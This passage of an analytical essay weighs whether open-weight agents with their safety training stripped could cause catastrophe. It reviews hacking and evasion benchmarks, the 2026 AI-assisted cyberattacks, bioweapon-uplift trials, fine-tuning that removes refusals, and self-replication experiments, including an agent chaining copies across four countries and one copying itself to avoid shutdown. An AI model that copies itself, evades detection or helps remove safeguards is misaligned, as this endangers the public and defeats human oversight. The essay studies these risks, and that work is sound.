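| Leading US models, July 2026 | Closed | 76% | 28.5 | Up to 7 in 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 100% | No figure | No figure |

The perfect score, which OpenAI announced at the model's launch, means ExploitBench can no longer measure the best models. GPT-6 Astra scored 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder, or the model may have seen discussions of the older ones during training. If familiarity helped GPT-6 Astra, it probably helped the open-weight models too, and they would also score lower on new vulnerabilities.

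### What a simulated network leaves out

The Last Ones has no defenders and no defensive software. An agent loses nothing by setting off an alarm, starts with access to the network, and knows, or could safely assume, that a route to the end exists. In a real company, security staff might cut off an intruder after its first clumsy step, and there may be no route it can follow. Zero Energy has no planted route and has better security controls, but it also has no defenders.

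AI agents haven't improved much at avoiding detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model scored 52% on evasion, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It succeeded on all of the company's short network-attack tasks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on all tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but didn't see it succeed against a fully hardened target. If the best closed model has trouble avoiding detection, open-weight models presumably do too.

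But some features of the tests make agents look weaker than they are. AISI and CAISI limited each run on The Last Ones to 100 million tokens, and an attacker with enough money can allow more. Lyptus Research measured the length of the hacking tasks a model can handle by how long a human expert would need for them. GPT-5.3-Codex went from about 3 hours to 10.5 hours when its limit rose from two million tokens to ten million. A real attacker can also step in when an agent gets stuck, while AISI's runs were meant to measure what the agent could do by itself.

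The lack of defenders in The Last Ones matters more for some targets than for others. A major bank has a security team that works around the clock, but many small firms have nobody watching for attacks, so the scenario may not be so unrealistic for them.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 3 November 2026, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents over the coming months. AI was finding software flaws quickly, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of those flaws, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

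Three weeks later, the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers who combined freely available hacking scaffolds, originally built for authorized security testing, with either "cheap, capable open models" or closed models accessed through illegal resellers. One such scaffold was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission.

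The two November statements conflict less than they seem to. The NCSC said the attackers were finding old mistakes, such as a forgotten key or an unprotected connection, that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years, rather than exploiting anything novel. An agent can do that without reaching the last stage of ExploitBench. It has to search thoroughly, retry after failures and cost very little to run, and the open-weight models of 2026 already do these things well enough.

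These agents were also noisy, so defenders could detect them easily, which matches the weakness in evasion that Irregular measured. This suggests that the simulated networks, which don't penalize noise, overstate how well such agents would do against a company that monitors its network. The NCSC said that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, but warned that later scaffolds might be stealthier.

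The FBI gave a similar warning on 5 December. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organizations around the world, including governments and the police. (A presidential order tells US agencies to call AI "super intelligence", so the title doesn't mean that the attackers had superhuman AI.) Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) notes that the FBI didn't name the culprits or the agencies attacked. Earlier that week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

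People still chose the targets and supervised the agents in these campaigns, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of the warning and the press coverage. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient but not to change their goals much. The attacks are evidence that agents can now do much of the work of a break-in, but unlike ChaosGPT, these agents were not left alone with a destructive goal.

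### How many attackers used stripped models?

Nobody has published a figure for the share of these attacks that used stripped open-weight models. The NCSC mentions open models and resold access together without giving proportions, and an open model hasn't necessarily had its safety training stripped. The FBI describes the attackers' software and behavior in its account of the campaigns but doesn't say which AI models they used.

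The timing doesn't identify the cause either. The rise began in September, just after Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights and a startup began selling a stripped version. But Moonshot had published Kimi K3 in late July, and a popular attack scaffold had also appeared in July. Any of these, or the resellers, could have contributed.

Many attackers may not have bothered to strip out safety training. In the government and Irregular tests, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 rarely or never refused to attack a network, so an attacker using one of them would have gained little from a stripped copy.

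Better records may not become available soon. The blogger joshuasaxe181906 argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that private AI agents could transform the criminal economy because they help with many tasks at once, from breaking in to spreading across a victim's network. The post cites Anthropic's reports on hackers who used its models for such tasks. No developer can write such a report about an open-weight model running on an attacker's own hardware, so the documented cases will tend to involve closed models even if most attackers have moved to open ones.

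## Could such an agent help make weapons, copy itself or keep itself running?

Breaking into computers can do great damage, but it probably wouldn't destroy humanity by itself. An agent trying to do that would need a weapon that could kill on an enormous scale. If its plan were slow, it would also have to keep itself running long enough to finish, perhaps by copying itself to other machines. Researchers have tested some of these abilities, mostly in conditions much easier than those a real attacker would face.

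### A stripped model and a pandemic virus

In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) gave 17 people from the Boston area one to three hours with two versions of Llama 2 70B. One version had its safety training. The other was an already published stripped model that the team trained further on virology papers. The participants ranged from non-experts to graduate students in biology. The team told them to play bioterrorists who wanted the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic and to be open about their intentions. The team chose that virus because people today have enough immunity to make it unlikely to spread.

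The original model almost always refused, while the stripped one nearly always tried to answer, and all but one of the participants found it much more helpful. No participant got enough information to obtain the virus, though one came very close. The stripped model also invented references and facts, which wasted a lot of the participants' time. In the team's own tests, it could lead a user who recognized its mistakes through the easiest route in 30 minutes, though someone who knows that much has less need of the model.

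The experiment had no group that used only the internet, so it can't show how much the model added. *Propaganda or Science*, a LessWrong essay about the evidence linking open-weight models to bioterrorism, dismisses the paper as more advocacy than science. The essay argues that a model adds to the danger only if it provides information that people can't easily find elsewhere, and if the lack of that information is a real obstacle to making a weapon. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb, for instance, is probably getting refined uranium, so a better physics tutor would help little.

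But lack of knowledge may sometimes be the obstacle. The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo failed to make biological weapons although its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology. The essay quotes speculation that the scientist misunderstood something basic that a chatbot would readily have explained.

In a reply to the essay, one of the researchers accepted that the experiment doesn't show that the models of 2023 helped non-experts more than a search engine would, but stood by the paper's larger claim that later models will work as cheap expert tutors and that publishing their weights will let anyone remove the safeguards. The claim about safeguards has held up well, but better experiments were needed to test the one about tutors.

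### From written advice to laboratory work

Models now help novices a great deal with the written side of biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compared non-experts who used leading models with others who used only the internet. Those with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a difficult virology experiment. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* says this made success "almost five times more likely", which overstates the result because odds aren't probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the figure would imply a 54% success rate for the model group, which is 2.7 times as high.

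*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also found that novices with models did much better on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. Their accuracy was over 17%, compared with about 5% for novices without models.

Laboratory work is harder to learn from text because much of it depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practicing. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models can make up for a lack of this knowledge. For eight weeks, 153 people with little experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. They received training in safety and in using language models, but not in the laboratory work. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic,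 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

Four of the people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of those without (6.6%). These numbers are too small to detect a moderate difference. Growing cells was the task where most people succeeded, and 69% of those with models finished it, compared with 55% of those without. People with models also got further through nearly every stage of the work, though both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. So the models of mid-2025 probably helped somewhat, but they certainly didn't give novices the skills of a virologist.

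In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models, and found that both bad advice and a lack of hands-on skill held participants back. One task began with a choice of materials and method, which a good model should get right from written information alone. Of the 60 people with models who got as far as requesting materials, 31 used the wrong materials or method, 17 chose correctly but failed at the bench, and 12 succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing the right materials. That made manual skill look like a much bigger obstacle than it was, and some people took the result as proof that skill was the barrier.

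Rodriguez and colleagues, of RAND and SecureBio, found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might well show a larger benefit. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, also took part in the Llama 2 experiment. Jia, Bostock and Mak, also writing for SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that inexperience offers little protection because the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills. Transformer reports that AISI's internal studies also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

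Even so, making a weapon is much harder than completing practice tasks in a well-stocked laboratory. A real attacker would have to get the materials and equipment, work in secret, and produce something that works outside the laboratory. These experiments also measure how much AI helps a person. An agent acting on its own has no hands, so it would need people to do the physical work, whether willing accomplices or people it paid or deceived. Its operator could do the work, but the operator's skill and patience would then limit the plan.

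There is less public evidence on chemical weapons. AISI found that leading models answer open-ended chemistry questions better than people with doctorates, but this is weak evidence about whether a novice could make a chemical weapon with a model's help.

### Training an open-weight model for harm

The recent laboratory trial used closed models. The most thorough public study of an open-weight model is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). It is the basis for OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss-120b stayed below "High" risk even after hostile fine-tuning. In biology, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat.

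The team imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain a finished model but couldn't build one from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to bring the model's refusals close to zero. They then gave one copy a web browser and trained it on biology, and trained another copy on hacking.

The biology copy scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3, a closed model also rated below "High", on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the rest. On four tests by SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than China's DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The hacking copy never got through a simulated network without hints.

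Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, and the specialized training added comparatively little. Refusals are cheap to remove and a browser is a standard part of a scaffold, so someone with a few hundred dollars could probably get much of the benefit that OpenAI got from an expensive effort.

OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in a reassuring result, but Wallace and colleagues are frank about the study's weaknesses. Their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple, so a determined attacker might do better. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they underestimated how dangerous those models already were.

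Part of the case for release was that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download. OpenAI found that on most of its biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well. But as Wallace and colleagues point out, each developer can say that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, and a series of such releases can still lead to a very dangerous model.

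Open-weight models have improved a lot since then, and Kimi K2.5 roughly matched some strong closed models. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This doesn't mean the tests showed that they would, and the laboratory trial suggests that the help was modest at the time. But a stripped copy of an equally capable open-weight model would have none of those extra safeguards.

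### Copying itself to another computer

An agent that spreads to other machines is harder to stop, because people have to find and shut down every copy. Open-weight models are better suited to this than closed ones because the agent can copy the whole model to each new machine. Copies of an agent that runs on a closed model still depend on the developer's computers.

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) told agents to make a separate, running copy of themselves. An agent using Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in five of ten trials and one using Qwen2.5 72B in nine, and neither model refused in any trial.

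The main trials were less alarming than the title suggests. The agent started in the folder that held its own files and made the copy on the same computer, which had enough chips to run two copies at once. It didn't have to break into anything, pay for anything or hide. The task was ordinary system administration, though it sometimes took over 30 steps, and in one failed trial the agent shut down its own model by mistake. Pan and colleagues also showed an agent copying itself to avoid a shutdown, but only after they had added code instructing it to do so. Their follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), tested eight families of models and found that the ability appears once a model passes a certain level of general capability.

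*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier tests left out the break-in or never joined the stages together. RepliBench (2025) scored four skills separately: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, setting them up on new hardware, and persisting there. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored over 50% on 15 of the benchmark's 20 groups of tasks when given ten attempts at each task. But an agent needs all four skills in a single run, and usually on the first or second try.

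Air and colleagues, most of them at the research group Palisade, tested agents on the whole sequence of breaking into a test server, copying a model and the agent's software onto it, and starting a working copy there. The closed models copied Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own.

| Model | Weights | Runs refused | Working copy, all runs | Working copy, runs without a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
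| Qwen3.5-122B | Open | 62% | 7% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Open | 0% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 19% | 27% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 56% | 15% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 10% | 72% | 81% |

The last column is a reasonable guess at how a stripped copy would do. By that measure, stripping would more than double the success rate of Qwen3.5-122B and make no difference to Qwen3.6-35B. Even with refusals gone, the best open-weight model failed two times out of three, so in this test a lack of ability was a larger obstacle than refusals. But ability is improving fast. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded only 6% of the time.

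In another demonstration, the researchers gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B, running on a machine in Canada. It produced a working copy in the United States, which produced one in Finland, which produced one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers stopped it.

The researchers made several steps easy. Each server had one simple flaw and no defensive software, and it stored the login details that the agent needed. The instructions gave the target's address and set out the main stages. The biggest help was that every target had plenty of disk space and chips powerful enough to run the model. Few servers on the open internet have such hardware, and Air and colleagues think that finding ones an agent can also break into is probably the main bottleneck. But they used ordinary scaffolds and didn't train any model for the task, so an attacker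 who built a custom scaffold and trained a model for the task might get better results.

For copies to multiply without human help, each must produce more than one new copy, on average, before somebody removes it. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of attempts on the second server in the laboratory chain and 6% on the third. At those rates, a copy would need roughly 11 to 16 attempts for each success. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so an agent could make that many attempts in a day or so, but it would have to find that many badly protected servers with suitable chips.

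The copying also leaves traces. Qwen3.5-122B's weights take up about 119 gigabytes, so the transfer may be noticed, and a sudden rise in a hijacked chip's use may also attract attention. But the suitable hardware is at AI companies, where large transfers and busy chips are normal and so less likely to stand out.

None of these agents tried to copy itself without being told to. AISI also saw no model attempt this spontaneously, though success on its simplified self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. This is less reassuring when the operator is hostile and can give the instruction. Such an operator may not need self-copying at first, because they can rent a second machine and copy the files by hand.

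### The cost of running for months

A plan to destroy humanity would presumably take months, and somebody would have to provide computing power throughout. Air and colleagues estimate that renting one A100 chip, enough to run Qwen3.6-27B, costs $1 to $2 an hour. Two H100 chips, enough to run Qwen3.5-122B, cost $5 to $8 an hour. The table extends these prices to longer periods and to Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

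| Model | Chips with 80 gigabytes of memory | Cost per hour | Cost for 30 days | Cost for 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 | $1–2 | $720–1,440 | $4,320–8,640 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 2 | $5–8 | $3,600–5,760 | $21,600–34,560 |
| Kimi K3 | At least 20 | $50–80 | $36,000–57,600 | $216,000–345,600 |

The figures for Kimi K3 are a rough estimate. They assume the same price per chip as for the H100s and count only the memory that holds the weights. A working model needs more memory, so the true cost is probably higher. But one installation can answer many requests at once, so the same money could support several agents. Most lone attackers couldn't afford a few hundred thousand dollars, but a government or a successful criminal gang could.

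Paying a company that already hosts the model is far cheaper because its customers share the hardware, which is why DeepSeek's V4-Pro could attempt a simulated network attack so cheaply. But a host can inspect the requests and close the account, just as OpenAI could have cut off ChaosGPT. Renting bare chips gives an attacker more privacy, although the owner can still switch them off after a complaint or a missed payment. An agent could also steal computing power until the victim noticed. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, so an agent that relied on stolen machines would have to keep moving to new ones.

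No hosting company can shut off a model that runs on its operator's own computer. Qwen3.6-27B is small enough to run on the best consumer graphics cards, so an attacker could run it at home for the price of the card and the electricity. The main drawback is that a model this small is less capable. Kimi K3, about 100 times as large, is the only open-weight model known to have completed AISI's simulated company attack. Larger models also tend to know more about dangerous subjects, as the safety gap tests showed with biology.

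Qwen3.6-27B copied itself more reliably than Qwen3.5-122B, an older model more than four times its size. If small models keep improving at this rate, a home computer will eventually run a model as capable as today's Kimi K3, though defenders will have better models by then too.

Shutting down an open-weight agent doesn't necessarily end its plan. If the operator has kept a record of the agent's work, they can run the same weights on another machine and continue from that record. To stop the plan permanently, the police would have to find the operator, or the agent would have to lose its money and every copy of its records. An agent without an operator would have to protect its money and records by itself.

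## Is capability or hostile intent the limit?

At present, lack of capability is mainly what stops an agent from destroying humanity on someone's orders. People will give the order, as ChaosGPT's creator did, and a stripped model will usually comply, but no known open-weight agent could carry it out. A serious argument on the other side is that intent matters more, because almost nobody wants everyone dead. The risk depends on both, and capability is changing much faster than intent.

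### The case for capability

A compliant model and a scaffold with tools are already cheap or free, and anyone can give an agent a destructive goal. If refusals had been the main obstacle, agents should have become far more dangerous as soon as people learned to remove them from models. Instead, most of the agents on record failed because they lost track of their plans, got stuck at a hard step or had nothing dangerous to work with.

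The best evidence from outside AI is the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had strong hostile intent. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, notes that it also had impressive resources and dedicated staff, and takes its failure as a sign that biological weapons are much harder to make than many people had alleged. In 1990 the cult sprayed botulinum toxin from trucks near US military bases, Japan's parliament and the Imperial Palace. The toxin was harmless and nobody noticed the attacks, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*. In 1993 the cult released anthrax over a neighborhood, where some pets and birds died but no people were hurt. Bleek notes in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* that these failures did not discourage the cult.

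Aum Shinrikyo did better with chemical weapons than with biological ones. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the main study of the cult's weapons programs, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011). In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he attributes the difference to practical skill, because growing bacteria takes more hands-on skill than chemical work does. The cult was rich and determined, had its own laboratories, and spent years developing these weapons, but it came nowhere near killing everyone.

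### The case for intent

The philosopher Émile Torres has argued that people who worry about dangerous technology pay too little attention to who would use it. *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) compares two imaginary worlds. In the first, nearly every citizen has access to many kinds of world-destroying weapon. In the second, a quarter of the population has access to a single such weapon. The first world is safer, despite having more weapons and more people with access to them, if nobody there wants to use them and someone in the second world does.

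Some real-world evidence supports this. Many thousands of people have enough training in microbiology to be dangerous, but hardly any have tried to use it to cause harm. Bleek counts Aum's program as one of only two known attempts of its kind by anyone other than a state. The other was the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States. The FBI blamed a scientist at an army biodefense laboratory, who would have had far more skill than the cult, but whoever sent the handful of letters wasn't trying to wipe out humanity.

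Even Aum is a doubtful example of a group that wanted human extinction, because its leader taught that the faithful would survive the coming apocalypse. *The map of agents which may create x-risks* lists the Islamic State and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement as groups willing to end the world but without the technology. These examples are doubtful too, because the Islamic State wanted to rule people, which requires survivors, and the extinction movement asks people to stop having children voluntarily.

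Some people would kill everyone if they could. Torres calls them "omnicidal" agents. They include people who believe the world must end before it can be saved, people who think human extinction would benefit nature or end suffering, and people with a personal grudge against everybody. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) gives historical examples of several types. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how many such people there are. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* observes that there are so few cases that much of the analysis is based on a single cult.

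The record of restraint may also be a poor guide to what people would do with a capable agent, because mass killing has always taken a lot of commitment. Aum's members built laboratories and kept going through years of failure, which someone acting on a passing grudge doesn't do. If an agent could plan and persist on its own, its operator would only have to want destruction for as long as it takes to type the instruction, and might not even mean it. ChaosGPT's creator may well have been joking, but a capable agent with the same five goals would have been dangerous anyway. So hostile intent is scarce partly because capability is scarce, and better agents would probably increase the number of people who count as willing.

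### How the two combine

Suppose that ten million people can run an agent and that one in a million sets it on destroying humanity. That gives ten attempts. If each has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.01)^10 ≈ 0.096, or about 10%

All of these numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. The table shows what happens to the total when they change.

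| Number of attempts | 0.01% chance each | 1% chance each | 10% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.6% | 65% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

While the total risk is small, halving the number of attempts reduces it about as much as halving each attempt's chance of success. In that sense, neither capability nor intent is the sole limit. But if the chance per attempt is close to zero, the number of attempts hardly matters. A thousand attempts with a one-in-a-billion chance each add up to a risk of only one in a million. This is roughly the situation with extinction today, so limited capability does more than lack of intent to keep the risk low. If the chance per attempt ever reached 10%, safety would depend on almost no one wanting to try, and even ten people trying would be far too many.

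These calculations depend heavily on the assumption that the attempts are independent. All ten operators might use the same model, with the same weaknesses. In the extreme case, there is a 1% chance that the model is good enough for all ten to succeed, and otherwise they all fail. Each attempt still has a 1% chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 1% instead of about 10%.

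The attempts can also affect each other. A failed one might make the next one harder by alerting the police and leading companies to fix whatever it exploited. It might also give other attackers a method to improve on. The people who want to kill everyone aren't a random sample of those who can run an agent. They may be more isolated and disorganized than average, which would lower their chances, but the anthrax letters suggest that one of them could be an expert.

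If people make ten attempts a year and each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds within a decade is about 63%. The model would improve over that time, so later attempts would probably have a better chance than early ones.

### The unilateralist's curse

People who discuss ChaosGPT often bring up the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In the scenario, several people can each take an action that would affect everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each decides alone whether the action is a good idea. Only one of them has to act for it to happen, so the person most optimistic about the action determines the outcome.

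Suppose an action is harmful and each person has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it good. With one person, it happens 10% of the time, and with five, it happens 41% of the time, even though no one is more careless. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as a real example. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, approaches the problem through the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

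The arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse also applies to hostile agents, but the psychology differs. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people hold back from acting alone and give weight to what the rest of the group thinks. That could help someone who has made an honest mistake, but it is useless against an operator who knows that everybody else objects and wants to cause harm. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* also notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support the principle.

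The curse does apply directly to two other groups: people who sincerely believe that extinction would be a mercy, and AI developers. If ten companies have equally dangerous models and nine keep the weights private, the least worried company can still make the capability public by releasing its own, without wishing anyone harm. Torres's 2023 work accounts for this kind of responsibility by combining omnicidal agents with what the researcher Luke Kemp calls "Agents of Doom", the powerful organizations that produce most of the world's catastrophic risk in pursuit of ordinary aims.

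### Which capabilities are missing?

"Capability" covers at least four different things, and open-weight agents are much closer to having some of them than others.

Knowledge is probably the smallest obstacle, because the largest open-weight models have plenty of it and keep it when their safety training is removed. Their main gap is laboratory skill, which is partly a physical problem.

Money and computing power mainly limit lone attackers, because cheaper hardware can run only weaker models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026, the best model that ran on a single chip scored 23 points below the leading model on a broad index of AI ability, and the best that ran on one server scored 10 points below it.

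The lack of physical means is a much bigger obstacle. Nearly any plan to kill billions of people would depend on human helpers, any of whom might make a mistake or call the police. Cyberattacks don't need such helpers, which is probably why they are the first serious real-world harm that agents have done.

The remaining obstacle is acting well over a long period, and this is the one that researchers have measured best.

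### How long a task can an agent complete?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures this with what it calls a time horizon. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take, then has an agent attempt the same tasks. Agents do worse on tasks that took people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the agent has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, not that it can run for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that when agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people do.

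In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

Those are closed models. A lag in months translates into a difference in task length like this:

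ratio = 2^(lag / doubling time)

AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in hacking, which gives a ratio between 2^(4/3.6) and 2^(7/3.6), or 2.2 to 3.8. If the same lag held for other work, open-weight agents could handle tasks roughly a half to a quarter as long as the best closed ones can. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests, but there are broader estimates. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index of general ability and found that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on 3 December. Mozilla calculated a lag of 4.4 months from METR's data.

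| Lag measured by | Kind of ability | Lag | Tasks shorter by a factor of | Equivalent of a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | 93 days | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| Mozilla | Mostly software | 4.4 months | 2.3 | 12 hours |
| AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | 2.2 to 3.8 | 7 to 12.5 hours |
| Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | 3.2 to 3.8 | 7 to 8.5 hours |

The last two columns assume METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. Mozilla calculated a smaller ratio, 1.74, because it estimated that closed models' horizons were doubling only every 5.5 months. The same lag in months means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster.

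None of these horizons is precise. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's method and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. However, a plausible error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

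A bigger problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and a definite right answer. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google, using the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Agents also do worse when the work calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

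Carrying out a plan to destroy humanity would take a lot of judgment, with very few clear instructions to follow. An open-weight agent that can do a day's programming is therefore probably much further from being able to carry out such a plan than one would infer from the figures in the table.

### Does the limit expire on a schedule?

If METR's trend continued at its current pace, the best closed models would be able to do a year of one skilled person's work in October 2028, and open-weight models between February and May 2029. A year of work is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times the current 27-hour horizon, so reaching it would take 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months. One could argue that once anyone can download a model that does a year of expert work unaided, capability will no longer be a limit and only the scarcity of intent will remain.

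The argument is right that open-weight models will probably reach whatever level of ability someone considers dangerous some time after closed models do, and that stripping will remain cheap unless developers find a way to prevent it. Its dates are much less reliable, and three replies suggest that the limit could last longer than the trend implies.

#### Killing everyone is a different kind of task

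METR's scale consists of tasks that people have done, or whose length they could at least estimate. Nobody has ever destroyed humanity, so no one can say how many hours of skilled work it would take, and it may not be possible with any amount. Aum's scientists put in far more than 2,000 hours without succeeding.

Causing human extinction also differs in kind from an ordinary attack. An attack on a city could kill a million people and leave more than 99.9% of humanity alive, alert and looking for whoever did it. A plan for extinction has to keep working while governments respond to it, and it has to reach everyone, including the last survivors in places such as remote islands and bunkers, who are the hardest to reach.

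An agent also could not practice killing everyone. AI has improved fastest at mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers, which lets developers train models on huge numbers of attempts. A computer cannot check a plan to kill everyone in this way, and an attempt in the real world would expose the plan. These are good reasons to think that extinction will remain out of reach long after smaller disasters become possible. They do not make those smaller disasters less likely, and one could still kill a million people.

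#### The lag may widen

In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, published in June 2026, Dborin (2026) projected that the shrinking gap between open-weight and closed models on one popular index would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin didn't take this entirely seriously, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. Raschka's published measurement for 3 December showed the best open-weight model still three months behind.

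The lag varies too much for a straight line to be of much use. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. It was 93 days behind 29 days later, only because no better open-weight model had come out. Raschka also compared only public models, and the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

There is some reason to expect the gap to grow. METR studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the acceleration probably comes from AI. A company whose best models help build the next ones could pull away from rivals that don't have them. METR's *Independent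 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, so the evidence is hard for outsiders to assess. Developers of open-weight models also use AI in their research, so they may speed up too.

A widening lag would postpone the danger rather than prevent it. If the lag grew from six months to a year, open-weight models would reach any given level of capability six months later than they otherwise would. To keep them below that level permanently, the lag would have to grow by a month every month, which would mean open-weight models had stopped improving.

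#### Defenders have better models

A delay is still valuable if people use it. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. This can work very well in software, where developers can use a closed model to find and fix a flaw before an open-weight model is able to find it. Attackers then need more capable models as models improve, so an open-weight model that would have been devastating in 2026 might achieve little in 2029.

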